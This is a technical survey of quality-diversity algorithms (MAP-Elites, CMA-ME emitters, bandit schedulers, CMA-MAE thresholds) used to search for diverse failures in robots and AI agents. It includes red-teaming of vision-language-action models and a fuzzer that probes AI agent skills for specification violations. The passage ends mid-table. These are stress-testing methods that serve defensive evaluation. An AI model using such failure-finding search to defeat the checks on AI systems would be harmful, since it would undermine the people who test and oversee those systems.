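# Emitter, gradient-based and latent-space quality-diversity search for agent failures

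## Searching for many different failures instead of the worst one

Quality-diversity optimisation is a family of search algorithms that return a collection of good solutions differing in ways the user chooses, whereas an ordinary optimiser returns a single best solution. It comes from evolutionary computation, which improves candidate solutions through repeated random variation and selection, and researchers have used it to build repertoires of robot gaits, game levels and engineering designs. When it is used for testing, the solutions are test scenarios, and a scenario counts as good when the robot or software agent under test does badly in it, so the search returns a collection of varied failures.

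Studies with human participants cover few environments and few kinds of human behaviour, and testers cannot simulate every scenario in a continuous space. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024), a review of the field, gives the example of a robot arm that helps a person steam vegetables. In the user study, the person pours the boiling water into the sink, the arm puts the pot back on the stove, and the test goes well. In the home where the arm is later used, the stove is far from the sink, and one day the person forgets to empty the pot. The arm stretches out with the full pot, reaches its torque limits and drops it. To find this accident in advance, a search has to vary the kitchen and the person's behaviour together.

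### The problem and its vocabulary

A scenario is a list of n numbers, the scenario parameters θ, which might set where objects stand and how a simulated person behaves. The system under test is the agent, policy or algorithm whose failures the tester seeks, and it stays fixed during the search. An evaluation runs one scenario in the simulator one or more times and returns an objective and some measures. The objective f(θ) is a single number that rises as the system under test does worse, such as the time it takes to finish a task. The measures m(θ) are quantities the tester wants to vary across scenarios, such as how cluttered the scene is or how erratically the person acts. Many papers call them behaviour characteristics or behaviour descriptors.

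Ideally the search would find, for every attainable combination of measure values s, the scenario with m(θ) = s and the highest f. The measures are continuous, so that would take infinitely many scenarios. Algorithms therefore divide the measure space into M cells and keep one scenario per cell. The divided space with its contents is the archive, and the scenario that currently holds a cell is that cell's elite. The goal becomes to maximise

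J = f(θ₁) + f(θ₂) + … + f(θ_M),

where θᵢ is the elite of cell i and an empty cell adds zero. The value of this sum is the QD-score of the archive. Coverage is the share of cells that hold a scenario. The score only makes sense if f is never negative, since otherwise filling an empty cell could lower it.

The QD-score rises both when the search fills a new cell and when it replaces an elite with a worse failure, so the total alone can't be used to tell which happened. A cell also counts as filled when the robot succeeds slowly, so a high QD-score does not necessarily mean that the search found many failures.

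Maximising f alone can find a failure that teaches a designer nothing. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2021) tested software that helps people steer a robot arm by joystick. They point out that the worst case, in which the person pushes the stick the wrong way from start to finish, is easy to find and unlikely to happen. A designer wants to know how noisy the input can get before the assistance breaks, or how far apart two objects must be before the robot can tell which one the person is after. Answering these questions requires finding where failure begins along a measure, which takes more than a single point.

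Work on current robot models has the same problem. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searches for environments that cause failures in neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The search can change 25 parameters, including object positions, camera pose and lighting, and it scores each environment by the failure rate over four simulated runs. If all four runs fail, the environment scores zero, because the search is meant to find environments near the limit of what the model can do and the subsequent training step needs at least one successful run.

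They compared a newer quality-diversity algorithm with CMA-ES, a standard optimiser that samples candidates from a Gaussian distribution and adjusts the distribution towards the best ones, giving each method 3,200 rollouts. On two of the three models, CMA-ES, which maximised only the failure rate, found about as many usable environments as the quality-diversity search, but its environments clustered around a few configurations. On the third model, the more robust π0.5, the quality-diversity search found more usable environments. Sampling the parameters uniformly over their full ranges gave varied environments, but most were so hard that the model failed every time, and for π0-FAST none were usable.

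### MAP-Elites, step by step

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the basic algorithm, MAP-Elites, in full. For scenario search, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Draw some scenarios at random, simulate each one, and put it in the cell that matches its measures. If several land in one cell, keep the one with the highest objective.
2. Pick an elite θᵢ from the archive, with equal chances for all elites.
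3. Add Gaussian noise to its parameters: θ′ = θᵢ + σ·N(0, I). Here N(0, I) is a vector of independent standard normal draws and σ sets the size of the step.
4. Simulate θ′ to obtain f(θ′) and m(θ′).
5. Find the cell for m(θ′). If it is empty, store θ′ there. If it has an elite, replace the elite only if f(θ′) is higher. Otherwise throw θ′ away. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Failures compete only with others in the same cell, so a severe failure with an erratic user cannot replace a moderate one with a careful user. The algorithm needs only the simulation results, not access to the internals of the system under test.

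The search cannot aim at a particular cell, because nobody knows in advance which parameters lead to which measures. It can only vary the parameters and record where the result lands. Some cells stay empty because no scenario could fill them, others because the search missed them, and the archive looks the same in both cases. Mouret and Clune therefore judged coverage against the cells that a solution can fill. They also proposed a stricter metric, global reliability, which divides the objective of each cell's elite by the best value that any run of any algorithm has found for that cell, scores empty cells as zero, and averages over all cells that some run has filled.

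Mediocre elites are worth keeping because they can act as stepping stones to better ones. Mouret and Clune traced ancestry in an experiment that evolved small neural networks for a pattern-recognition task. Most elites had parents in nearby cells, but the full lineages of the four elites they followed passed through many regions of the map. A search confined to one region could have missed those routes. Mouret and Clune presented their experiments as preliminary, and the task did not involve failures, but the mechanism does not depend on what f represents.

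Steps 2 and 3 invite improvement. Choosing parents more cleverly has so far brought little. Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues (2026), in *From Admission to Retention*, looked for signals that predict which offspring will survive in the archive and then favoured parents with those signals. On a planar-arm benchmark and two robot-locomotion tasks, a moderate bias did no better than picking parents uniformly, and a strong bias lowered the QD-score. (Their archive had no fixed grid, so the result may not carry over exactly.)

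Changing the mutation has paid off more. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, observed that elites with very different measures often have similar parameters. For a simulated arm with two joints, the random starting solutions lay evenly across the parameter space, and after 5,000 generations the elites had gathered in a small curved region of it. Competition tends to produce this, since a trait that helps in one cell often helps in others. Their line mutation picks a second elite θⱼ at random and stretches the noise along the line between the two:

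θ′ = θᵢ + σ₁·N(0, I) + σ₂·(θⱼ − θᵢ)·N(0, 1).

The last factor is a single random number, so the third term moves θ′ along the line in either direction. The steps shrink automatically where the elites lie close together, and the second term keeps some movement in all other directions. On a test function with 100 parameters, the new operator needed 10,000 evaluations to reach a level that a version with a fixed step length along the line reached in 60,000. Ordinary Gaussian mutation had not reached it after 100,000. The gain was much smaller for a six-legged walking robot, whose elites formed several separate clusters. There, about 7,270 of 10,000 cells were filled, against about 6,710, with 500,000 evaluations each. These experiments did not search for failures. In failure search, the benefit should depend on whether the failures have parameters in common, and failures with unrelated causes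 may not.

### Why uniform sampling leaves most of the archive empty

An even spread of parameters does not give an even spread of measures, so a tester who skips the search, samples the parameters uniformly and sorts the results into cells will fill the cells unevenly.

If a scenario has 100 independent parameters, each uniform on [0, 1], and the measure is their mean, then the measure has a standard deviation of (1/√12)/√100, or about 0.029. Nearly all samples therefore fall within three standard deviations of 0.5, between 0.41 and 0.59. If the tester divides the measure's range into 100 equal cells, uniform sampling fills about 18 of them, and even 10,000 samples fill only a handful more. Many scenarios have a mean below 0.1, but the chance of drawing one is about 10⁻⁵⁸ per sample, too small for any realistic number of random draws to find one.

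MAP-Elites gets further because it starts each step from an existing elite. With σ = 0.1, mutation shifts the mean of the 100 parameters by about 0.01, the width of one cell, so a child of an elite at 0.60 lands near 0.60. If it lands in an empty neighbouring cell, it stays there and can become a parent, so the archive gradually expands outwards.

MAP-Elites spreads slowly, though. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (Fontaine, Togelius and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the successor algorithm CMA-ME, presents a benchmark built around this distortion, with two measures that each add up half of the parameters. Even with its step size tuned for coverage, MAP-Elites filled 40% of the cells with 20 parameters and only about 15% with 100. The benchmark uses mathematical test functions without a simulator, chosen to make the distortion severe.

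### Two bottles and a joystick

The 2021 study by Fontaine and Nikolaidis is a small but complete example of the problem. A user steers a robot arm's gripper by joystick towards one of two bottles on a table. The robot is not told which bottle the user wants, so it infers this from the joystick movements and helps by moving towards the likely goal, which roboticists call shared autonomy. The study tests a published algorithm, shared autonomy via hindsight optimization, which keeps a probability for each bottle, updates it with every input, and adds a motion that lowers the expected remaining cost under those probabilities. Fontaine and Nikolaidis chose it partly because they had found it robust.

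Nine numbers describe a scenario. Four are the table coordinates of the bottles, within an area of 25 by 20 centimetres that the arm can always reach. The other five alter the simulated user's path, which would otherwise be a straight line from the gripper's starting point to the desired bottle. Each one shifts one of five intermediate waypoints sideways by up to 5 centimetres. The user commands a velocity towards the next waypoint in proportion to its distance, so the input weakens as the gripper gets close.

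The objective is the time the gripper takes to reach the user's bottle, with a limit of 10 seconds. In the main setting, the two measures are the distance between the bottles, divided into 25 intervals, and "human variation", the square root of the sum of the squared disturbances, divided into 100 intervals. This gives 2,500 cells. A second setting replaces human variation with "human rationality", which estimates how consistently the user heads for the goal and has 101 intervals. A third setting adds another bottle.

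Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared MAP-Elites with random search, which sampled the parameters uniformly, and with CMA-ES, which maximised completion time. They gave CMA-ES a large initial step and restarts with growing populations to make it explore. Neither random search nor CMA-ES keeps an archive, so they sorted all the scenarios these two methods generated into cells afterwards. The table gives coverage and then QD-score, averaged over five runs of 10,000 evaluations.

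| Algorithm | Distance and rationality, 2 bottles | Distance and variation, 2 bottles | Distance and variation, 3 bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 22.3%; 3,464 | 48.4%; 7,782 | 41.9%; 7,586 |
| CMA-ES | 24.8%; 4,540 | 38.9%; 7,422 | 34.5%; 7,265 |
| MAP-Elites | 62.8%; 10,128 | 63.0%; 11,216 | 57.4%; 11,204 |

MAP-Elites wins everywhere, but it wins on breadth. Dividing the QD-score by the number of filled cells in the main setting gives roughly 7.1 seconds per elite for MAP-Elites, 7.6 for CMA-ES and 6.4 for random search. CMA-ES held slower scenarios on average, and it held fewer of them, mostly in regions where failure comes easily. (The averages run over different cells, so they do not show that CMA-ES would win within any given cell.)

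The distortion explains why random search does poorly. Uniform samples cluster at the low end of the rationality measure, because one stray waypoint is enough to make a user look irrational, and in the middle of the variation measure. Given the ranges in the study, the chance of drawing a user who steers almost perfectly, with a variation below 1 centimetre, is about 1 in 19,000. This is the volume of a five-dimensional ball of radius 1 centimetre divided by that of a five-dimensional cube with 10-centimetre sides. A random search with 10,000 samples will more often than not contain no such user.

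The most interesting failure of the study lies in that corner. Much of the archive was as expected. The arm was quick when the bottles stood far apart and the user steered well, and it went to the wrong bottle when the input was very noisy. But it also timed out with users who steered almost perfectly. A replay of one of these elites showed that, as seen from the robot, one bottle stood closely behind the other. The user wanted the far one, but the arm approached the near one on the way and stayed there.

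They traced this to two causes in the code and the set-up. The robot's cost function includes a term that decreases near any bottle, so when the gripper passes close to the near bottle, the algorithm becomes confident that this bottle is the goal. The simulated user's command is also weak close to a waypoint, and the robot's own motion towards the wrong bottle cancels it. Removing the cost term fixed both this case and the noisy-input case they had examined. A user who pushed the stick as hard as possible would also have freed the arm, but would have had to fight the robot. The complete standstill is therefore partly due to the simulated user's weak commands, although the overconfidence comes from the algorithm.

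Fontaine and Nikolaidis then reproduced some of the generated scenarios on a real arm with a person at the joystick. This showed that such failures can happen outside the simulator, but not how often they would. According to Nikolaidis, the group later used the failures to redesign the robot's cost function so that the arm no longer gets stuck.

Neither measure records whether the bottles are in line. The search found aligned layouts because they are among the few that make the robot slow in cells with close bottles and straight steering, and a person had to look at the elites to notice the pattern. The authors suggest adding alignment as a measure in a second round. In practice, people choose measures over repeated rounds like this, and they can easily miss a failure whose cause no measure captures, since each cell shows only one example.

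The same procedure can compare two systems. In an experiment with one bottle and one obstacle, the authors tested linear policy blending, which adds the robot's command and the user's in fixed proportions. MAP-Elites found collisions even with nearly optimal users. The robot was heading round one side of the obstacle and the user round the other, and the blend of these two safe paths ran into it. Hindsight optimization avoided these collisions. An earlier theoretical analysis had described this flaw in blending.

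### Four difficulties that plain MAP-Elites leaves

Mutation is inefficient. Adding Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction assumes that every direction is equally promising, and once a region of the archive holds good elites, most children there fail to replace them, so their simulations are wasted. The problem is easy to miss with nine parameters and 10,000 evaluations, but it becomes the main difficulty with hundreds of parameters or a slow simulator.

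Failure scores are often flat. In the bottle task, every timeout scores 10 seconds, so no timeout can replace another, and each cell keeps the first one found. Within a region of timeouts, the search can't use the objective to decide where to go next. Success rates from a few runs are only slightly better, since four rollouts can give only five different values, and they are also noisy. The scenarios in the 2021 study were deterministic, so noise was not a problem there.

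Scenarios also need to be realistic. Fontaine and Nikolaidis kept theirs sensible by confining the bottles to a reachable patch of table and ignoring layouts in which they collide. A kitchen can't be constrained so simply. Independent sampling will put the pot out of the arm's reach, and the resulting failure is uninformative. Simulated people pose the same problem, as the weak joystick commands show, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis list realism in both environments and human inputs as future work.

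Simulation is also slow. A run of 10,000 bottle scenarios took about 20 minutes on 100 parallel threads, or 12 seconds of computing per scenario for a task that lasts at most 10 seconds. Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) later returned to the joystick task in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, replacing much of the simulation with learned models. They write that the earlier approach does not extend to more complex domains because simulation takes so long. Stochastic systems take even longer to test because each scenario needs several runs. Zhao and colleagues allowed each method 3,200 rollouts, which was enough to evaluate only 800 environments for an archive of 10,000 cells.

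## CMA-ME and its emitters

Fontaine and colleagues built CMA-ME by replacing the fixed mutation of MAP-Elites with CMA-ES, the optimiser used as a baseline in the joystick and robot-model tests. CMA-ES uses its earlier samples to set its search direction and step size. CMA-ME runs several copies of CMA-ES on one archive and changes the success criterion for each copy.

### How CMA-ES adapts its samples

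CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) keeps a Gaussian distribution over the n scenario parameters, with a mean μ, a step size σ and a covariance matrix Σ. The matrix describes how much each parameter varies and which parameters vary together. One generation runs as follows.

1. Draw λ scenarios, each θ = μ + σ·y, with y drawn from N(0, Σ).
2. Simulate them and rank them from best to worst.
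3. Move the mean to a weighted average of the better half: μ′ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …, where θ₁ is the top-ranked scenario. The weights add up to 1 and fall with rank.
4. Update the evolution path, a running record of where the mean has been heading: p′ = (1 − c)·p + k·(μ′ − μ)/σ. The constant c sets how quickly old moves fade, and k keeps the path's length on a steady scale.
5. Reshape the covariance: Σ′ = (1 − a − b)·Σ + a·p′p′ᵀ + b·(w₁y₁y₁ᵀ + w₂y₂y₂ᵀ + …). The small constants a and b are learning rates.
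6. Adjust σ. The algorithm compares the length of a second, similar path with the length that random selection would produce. If the path is longer, σ grows; if it is shorter, σ shrinks.

In the joystick-task failure where one bottle stood behind the other as seen from the robot, shifting one bottle sideways breaks the alignment, while shifting both the same way roughly preserves it. The top-ranked samples will therefore tend to be those in which both bottles moved together. Step 5 then gives Σ a positive covariance between the two sideways coordinates, so later samples shift the bottles together more often, whereas plain Gaussian mutation keeps moving them independently.

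The last term in step 5 loses the sign of each step, because a step y and its opposite −y contribute the same matrix yyᵀ. The evolution path keeps the sign of the mean's moves. If the mean moves the same way for several generations, the moves add up and the distribution stretches in that direction, but if it moves back and forth, they cancel.

CMA-ES uses the objective only to sort the samples, so multiplying every score by ten or squaring positive scores doesn't affect the search. A designer can also replace the sorting rule without changing the rest of the algorithm, as CMA-ME does.

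### Several searches on one archive

*pyribs* (Tjanaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a widely used software library, splits the algorithm into three components. The archive stores the elites, the emitters propose new scenarios, and a scheduler selects which emitter runs next. In CMA-ME, each emitter is a CMA-ES search with its own mean, step size and covariance, and the scheduler runs the emitters in order. An emitter proposes λ scenarios, the simulator evaluates them, and the archive accepts or rejects each one as in MAP-Elites. The emitter then receives the outcome and the size of the improvement for each scenario and updates its Gaussian. Fontaine and colleagues ran 15 emitters with 37 samples each in their experiments on test functions.

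When an emitter restarts, it picks a random elite as its new mean and resets the covariance, so it can start from a solution that another emitter added. Fontaine and colleagues defined three types of emitters, which differ in how they rank samples and when they restart.

The *optimising emitter* ranks solutions by the objective alone, as ordinary CMA-ES does. It does not use the archive while it runs, and it restarts only when its search converges.

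The *random-direction emitter* ignores the objective. At each restart it draws a random direction d in measure space, then ranks samples by how far their measures lie along d from those of the starting elite θ₀, computed as d·(m(θ) − m(θ₀)). In the joystick task, d might point towards closer bottles and steadier steering. CMA-ES then finds which parameter changes produce that shift in the measures. If no sample in a generation enters the archive, the emitter restarts from another elite with a new direction.

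The *improvement emitter* ranks scenarios by how much each one adds to the archive. For an occupied cell, the archive improvement is Δ = f(θ) − f(elite), and for an empty cell it is f(θ). Scenarios that fill empty cells rank first, sorted by objective, followed by scenarios that improve occupied cells, sorted by Δ. The restart rule is the same as for the random-direction emitter.

Suppose an emitter has drawn three scenarios, with the objective on a scale from 0 to 100.

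| Scenario | Objective | Elite in its cell | Improvement | Rank in plain CMA-ES | Rank in the improvement emitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | none | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 90 | 60 | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 95 | 94 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Plain CMA-ES, with its standard weights for three parents (about 0.64, 0.28 and 0.08), moves its mean most of the way to C, a severe failure much like one already in the archive. The improvement emitter moves its mean towards A, which lies in a part of the measure space that has no scenario yet.

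Sorting by Δ in a single stage gives a third ordering: B, A, C. The pyribs library offers both rules, calling the two-stage rule "2imp" and the single-stage rule "imp". *A Quality Diversity Approach to Evolving Model Rockets* (2025) used the two-stage rule for CMA-ME and the single-stage rule for its successor, CMA-MAE. In failure search, the two-stage rule ranks a scenario that the robot handles easily but that fills an empty cell above a big step towards a severe failure in an occupied cell. This suits a tester who wants to know where failure begins, but it uses simulations on harmless regions if only severe failures are of interest.

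The order of insertion can also affect the ranking. If a fourth scenario with an objective of 4 falls into the same empty cell as A, an archive that inserts scenarios one by one rejects it once A is there. An archive that compares the whole batch with its earlier contents, as pyribs does by default, credits both with a new cell.

### What the improvement ranking maximises

*Differentiable Quality Diversity* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2021) later justified the two-stage ranking using natural gradients. An ordinary gradient gives the direction in which a small change of parameters raises a function fastest. A natural gradient does this for a probability distribution and measures the size of a change by how much the distribution changes, so the result does not depend on how one writes down the mean and covariance. Earlier work, including *Theoretical foundation for CMA-ES from information geometric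 perspective* (2012), had shown that CMA-ES moves its distribution approximately along the natural gradient of the expected objective.

What remained was to find an objective that sorts scenarios exactly as the improvement emitter does. The QD-score J does not, since B would raise it by 30 and A only by 5. Fontaine and Nikolaidis add a bonus K for every filled cell:

J₂ = J + K × (number of filled cells), with K > 2·(max f − min f).

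On a scale from 0 to 100, K has to exceed 200. With K = 201, adding A raises J₂ by 206, adding B by 30 and adding C by 1, which gives the order A, B, C. The same ranking rule holds in general. A scenario that fills an empty cell ranks above one that improves an occupied cell, because the bonus K is larger than any possible improvement. If both fill empty cells, both receive K and are ranked by their objective values. If both improve occupied cells, neither receives K and they are ranked by Δ. Because CMA-ES depends only on the order, an improvement emitter behaves as though the gain in J₂ were its objective, so it approximates a natural-gradient step on J₂.

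The result does not fully establish that CMA-ME follows the gradient of the QD-score, because J₂ ranks filling one more cell above any single improvement, however large. The derivation also holds the archive fixed, whereas the archive changes after every generation, so the objective changes too. Fontaine and Nikolaidis assume that CMA-ES is robust enough to cope with these small changes. The 2012 analysis does not cover the error from estimating a gradient from a limited number of samples, which is the main weakness of a search whose simulations need a lot of compute.

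### The sphere function and Hearthstone

Fontaine and colleagues first tried the emitters on the benchmark described earlier, where each of the two measures is a sum over half of the parameters. Their sphere objective is a smooth bowl with a single optimum. The table lists coverage, then QD-score, from the 2019 preprint.

| Algorithm | 20 parameters | 100 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 40.4%; 337,125 | 15.6%; 133,547 |
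| CMA-ES | 14.4%; 120,210 | 7.0%; 58,128 |
| CMA-ME, optimising | 10.0%; 94,009 | 3.2%; 30,933 |
| CMA-ME, random-direction | 61.5%; 438,574 | 28.3%; 234,482 |
| CMA-ME, improvement | 59.5%; 501,514 | 20.9%; 190,230 |

The random-direction emitter filled the most cells in both cases, but the improvement emitter's elites scored higher on average, by about 18% with 20 parameters and 10% with 100. With 100 parameters, this did not make up for the cells it missed. On the second objective, the Rastrigin function, which adds many local optima to the bowl, the improvement emitter led in coverage with 20 parameters (64.5% against 60.5%) and the random-direction emitter led with 100 (28.4% against 26.0%). MAP-Elites covered 40.4% and 14.7%. Fontaine and colleagues tried 101 step sizes for MAP-Elites but did not tune the step size for CMA-ME, so the tuning did not favor CMA-ME.

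The optimising emitter filled fewer cells than plain CMA-ES in every setting. Its searches start from different elites but move toward the same high scores, and probably revisit the same cells on the way.

Adaptation helps on this benchmark because moving parameters together shifts their sum further than moving them independently. Independent noise of size σ on 50 parameters shifts their sum by about σ·√50, because most of the changes cancel. A step of the same length that moves all 50 parameters together shifts the sum by 50σ, about seven times as far. An emitter that has learned some of this shared direction therefore crosses the measure space much faster. Adaptation should help in the same way with scenario measures that add up many small contributions, such as total clutter or total deviation from a path. When a measure depends on only one or two parameters, the emitter has little to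 learn.

The other experiment used Hearthstone, a two-player card game in which each side tries to reduce the other's health to zero. Each solution was a neural network with 104 parameters that scored game states to determine how a player used a fixed, difficult deck. Every network played 200 games against six opponents. The objective was the average difference in health at the end of a game, and the measures were the average number of cards in hand and the average number of turns. The archive had 10,000 cells. Fontaine and colleagues ran five trials per algorithm, using only improvement emitters for CMA-ME. Each trial evaluated 50,000 policies over ten million games and took 12 hours on a cluster of 500 eight-core processors.

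| Algorithm | Coverage | QD-score | Best win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 16.49% | 15,275 | 43.4% |
| MAP-Elites | 21.23% | 30,122 | 48.6% |
| CMA-ME | 28.87% | 63,396 | 64.1% |

CMA-ME more than doubled the QD-score of MAP-Elites. It filled 36% more cells, and its average elite scored about 55% higher, so more of the gain came from quality than from coverage. CMA-ME also found the best single policy, beating CMA-ES, which searches only for that. Fontaine and colleagues suggest that CMA-ES got stuck on aggressive play, which wins a few games early on, while better strategies require learning to control the board first.

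These solutions were game-playing policies rather than tests, and the objective rewarded playing well. The ranking rules apply whatever f measures, but the result depended on finely graded and fairly stable scores, which most failure searches lack. The score here was a difference in health averaged over 200 games. A failure rate over four rollouts is coarse and noisy, so a ranking based on it has many ties and partly reflects chance.

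### Mixing emitter types

No emitter type performed best in every case, and a tester rarely knows in advance which one suits the problem. *Multi-Emitter MAP-Elites* (Cully, 2021) runs several types together and gives more evaluations to those that are currently succeeding. It uses the three CMA-ME emitters and a "random emitter", which reproduces MAP-Elites with the line mutation of Vassiliades and Mouret.

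Twelve emitters are active at a time, each proposing 50 solutions per generation. They come from a pool of 48, with 12 of each type, so the algorithm can devote every slot to one type if that works best. An active CMA-ES emitter keeps its slot until it meets one of CMA-ES's stopping criteria or until a whole generation adds nothing to the archive. The random emitter gives up its slot after each generation. To fill free slots, the algorithm treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to decide which slot machines to play while still learning what each pays. It picks the emitters with the highest values of

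R(e) + ζ·√(log t / N(e)).

R(e) is the share of emitter e's solutions that entered the archive, N(e) is how often the algorithm has used e, and t is the total count. The square root is large for rarely used emitters, so they get another try. The calculation uses only the last 50 generations because the best emitter type may change during the search. Cully set ζ to 0.05. If N counts solutions, as in the paper's pseudocode, and the window is full, an emitter with 50 recent solutions receives a bonus of about 0.02. The algorithm therefore chooses it over a well-tested emitter unless the latter's success rate is at least two percentage points higher.

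Cully tested the method on six tasks: the sphere function, the Rastrigin function with two pairs of measures, a planar arm with 100 joints, and a simulated six-legged robot that learns to walk either straight ahead or in all directions. The functions and the arm have 100 parameters and the robot has 36. Each algorithm ran 20 times for 20,000 generations, or 12 million evaluations per run.

On both Rastrigin tasks and on straight walking, the bandit mix reached a significantly higher QD-score than MAP-Elites and all three versions of CMA-ME. It scored slightly below the improvement emitter on the sphere and slightly below MAP-Elites on walking in all directions, but neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the planar arm, MAP-Elites had the highest QD-score by a statistically significant margin. Cully's summary that the mix always at least matches the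 best competitor therefore slightly overstates the results, though no other method came as close to matching the best on every task. MAP-Elites, for example, did badly on the sphere, where the improvement emitter needed fewer than 500 generations to reach the QD-score that MAP-Elites had after 20,000.

Moving along the line between two elites works well on the arm because the objective rewards equal joint angles, and most weighted averages of two good arm postures are also good.

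Mixing emitter types contributed more than the bandit did. A version with a fixed mix of three emitters of each type ended up close to the bandit version on most tasks. The bandit's main advantage was speed, and on the arm it reached the fixed mix's final score in half as many generations. Most of the reallocation took place in the first 2,500 generations, after which the proportions usually drifted back towards equal shares. At Cully's settings, 2,500 generations require 1.5 million evaluations, while the joystick study's 10,000 scenarios would last fewer than 17 generations. A bandit has little time to learn with so small a budget, so a fixed mix of emitters is probably the safer choice.

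The reward can also misdirect a search for failures, because it counts every solution that enters the archive equally. An emitter that fills cells with scenarios the robot passes easily receives more evaluations than one that slowly finds worse failures.

### Schedulers and restart rules since then

Tjanaka and colleagues broke down ten algorithms by component in 2023, and only Cully's used a bandit as its scheduler. *Monte Carlo Elites* (2021) instead uses a bandit to choose which elite to mutate, and two systems from 2026 use one to choose the kind of mutation.

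One of these does search for failures. *No Attack Required* (2026) presents SEFZ, a fuzzer (a program that mutates inputs to provoke errors) that looks for cases in which an AI agent's skill violates its specification. A skill is a package of instructions and code that the agent can load. SEFZ groups its mutation operators into arms and keeps a probability distribution over each arm's expected reward, starting from a uniform one. It draws one value from each distribution and uses the arm with the highest draw. Arms with little data have wide distributions and sometimes win the draw, so SEFZ explores without a separate bonus. The reward is a score between 0 and 1 for how useful the mutation was, so SEFZ can learn from partial progress, whereas Cully's bandit records only success or failure. A separate rule favours inputs for goals towards which the search has made little progress, so that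 the search does not concentrate on one easy goal.

*EPOCH* (2026) applies a similar idea to programs written by language models for optimisation problems. Its reward gives a weight of 0.6 to the share of problem instances on which a new program beats the best so far, 0.25 to the share of new programs that beat their best parent, and 0.15 to the share that are valid. The learned adjustment can at most double or halve an operator's weight, and a floor keeps every operator in use. An emitter scheduler could likewise reward new kinds of failure more than other archive entries, and use similar limits to avoid dropping an emitter type because of a bad start. However, neither system allocates evaluations among CMA-ES searches, so neither is evidence that a better scheduler would improve CMA-ME.

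More radically, *Discovering Quality-Diversity Algorithms via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (2025) replaces the hand-written rules with one learned from many sample problems, which governs how solutions compete for survival. It reports better results than several baselines on six robot-control tasks. None of this work involved searching for failures either.

Newer members of the CMA-ME family usually let an emitter run until one of CMA-ES's own stopping conditions applies, such as the distribution becoming too small. *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* (2026) compared this rule with a forced restart after 100 iterations, in an algorithm that uses a learned model to judge improvement. The standard rule was usually better with two measures, but the forced restart was always better with ten, and on one flat objective it raised the QD-score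 from about 2,064 to 7,982. There, an emitter could shrink onto a spot where the learned model was wrong and keep getting credit for improvements it had not made until the forced restart stopped it. The restart rule can evidently affect results, though the size of this effect will not carry over to plain CMA-ME, which has no learned model.

### The cost of the covariance and the loss of signal

Each emitter keeps its own full covariance matrix, which has n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries for n parameters: 45 for the nine parameters of the joystick task, 5,050 for 100 parameters and about half a million for 1,000. Storage is seldom the obstacle at these sizes, and a simulator that needs seconds per scenario takes far longer than the matrix arithmetic.

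The more serious problem is the number of evaluations needed to learn the matrix. CMA-ES has to use smaller learning rates as n grows, or the noise from a few samples would overwhelm Σ. At standard settings with 37 samples per generation, an emitter with nine parameters needs roughly 250 evaluations to replace most of the old content of Σ. An emitter with 25 parameters needs about 1,400, and one with 100 needs about 20,000. Zhao and colleagues could evaluate only 800 environments with 25 parameters. In the Hearthstone trials, several emitters with 104 parameters shared 50,000 evaluations, so if they used standard learning rates, the search probably relied mostly on the mean and the step size, which adapt much faster than Σ.

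Limited-memory versions, such as the one in *LM-CMA* (Loshchilov, 2015), store a small set of vectors instead of the full matrix, which makes computation feasible for large n. They still have to infer good directions from sampled scores. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) identifies this as the remaining weakness of CMA-ME, which uses no gradient to steer its samples, and with 1,000 parameters CMA-ME barely outperformed basic MAP-Elites on the sphere.

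The other weakness is that an improvement emitter learns only from scenarios that change the archive. If a whole generation changes nothing, the emitter restarts and discards its covariance. Suppose each of 37 samples has an independent 5% chance of entering the archive. A generation then adds nothing 15% of the time, and an emitter lasts about seven generations on average. At a 1% chance, 69% of generations add nothing, and the average life falls to about one and a half generations. The emitter then has no time to adapt, and CMA-ME becomes little more than MAP-Elites with a reset Gaussian around a random elite.

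Joystick timeouts all score the same, so early in a failure search an emitter leaves a region full of them even if worse behaviour lies just beyond. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2022) addresses this by comparing each new scenario's score with a gradually rising acceptance threshold instead of the elite's score.

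## Acceptance thresholds for flat and noisy failure scores

CMA-ME compares every scenario with the elite in its cell, which causes two problems in a search for failures. First, an emitter can leave a promising region too early. Suppose a cell's elite scores 0.3 out of 100 and the emitter finds a scenario in that cell that scores 99. The improvement is 98.7, so the emitter moves towards it. If the next generation produces a scenario that scores 100 in the same cell, the improvement is only 1, and almost any mediocre scenario that fills an empty cell ranks above it. The emitter therefore tends to leave regions where scores rise in small steps before it reaches the most severe failures.

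The other problem is ties. Joystick timeouts, for example, all score 10 seconds. If all the cells within the emitter's reach hold timeouts, every improvement is zero and the ranking can't guide the search. Nikolaidis notes that such ties are common among failures, and that a search has to leave these flat regions to find different kinds of failure.

### A threshold that rises gradually

CMA-MAE gives each cell an acceptance threshold t, which starts at the same minimum value t₀. When a scenario θ lands in a cell, the algorithm does the following.

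1. It computes the improvement over the threshold, Δ = f(θ) − t.
2. If f(θ) > t, it stores θ in the cell and raises the threshold: t ← (1 − α)·t + α·f(θ).
3. After the whole generation, it ranks the scenarios by Δ and updates the emitter's Gaussian as in CMA-ES.

The archive learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. To illustrate its effect, Fontaine and Nikolaidis set α = 0.5, start the thresholds at 0, and consider five candidates in a row that score 100 in the same cell.

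| Candidate | Threshold before | Improvement in CMA-MAE | Threshold after | Improvement in CMA-ME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
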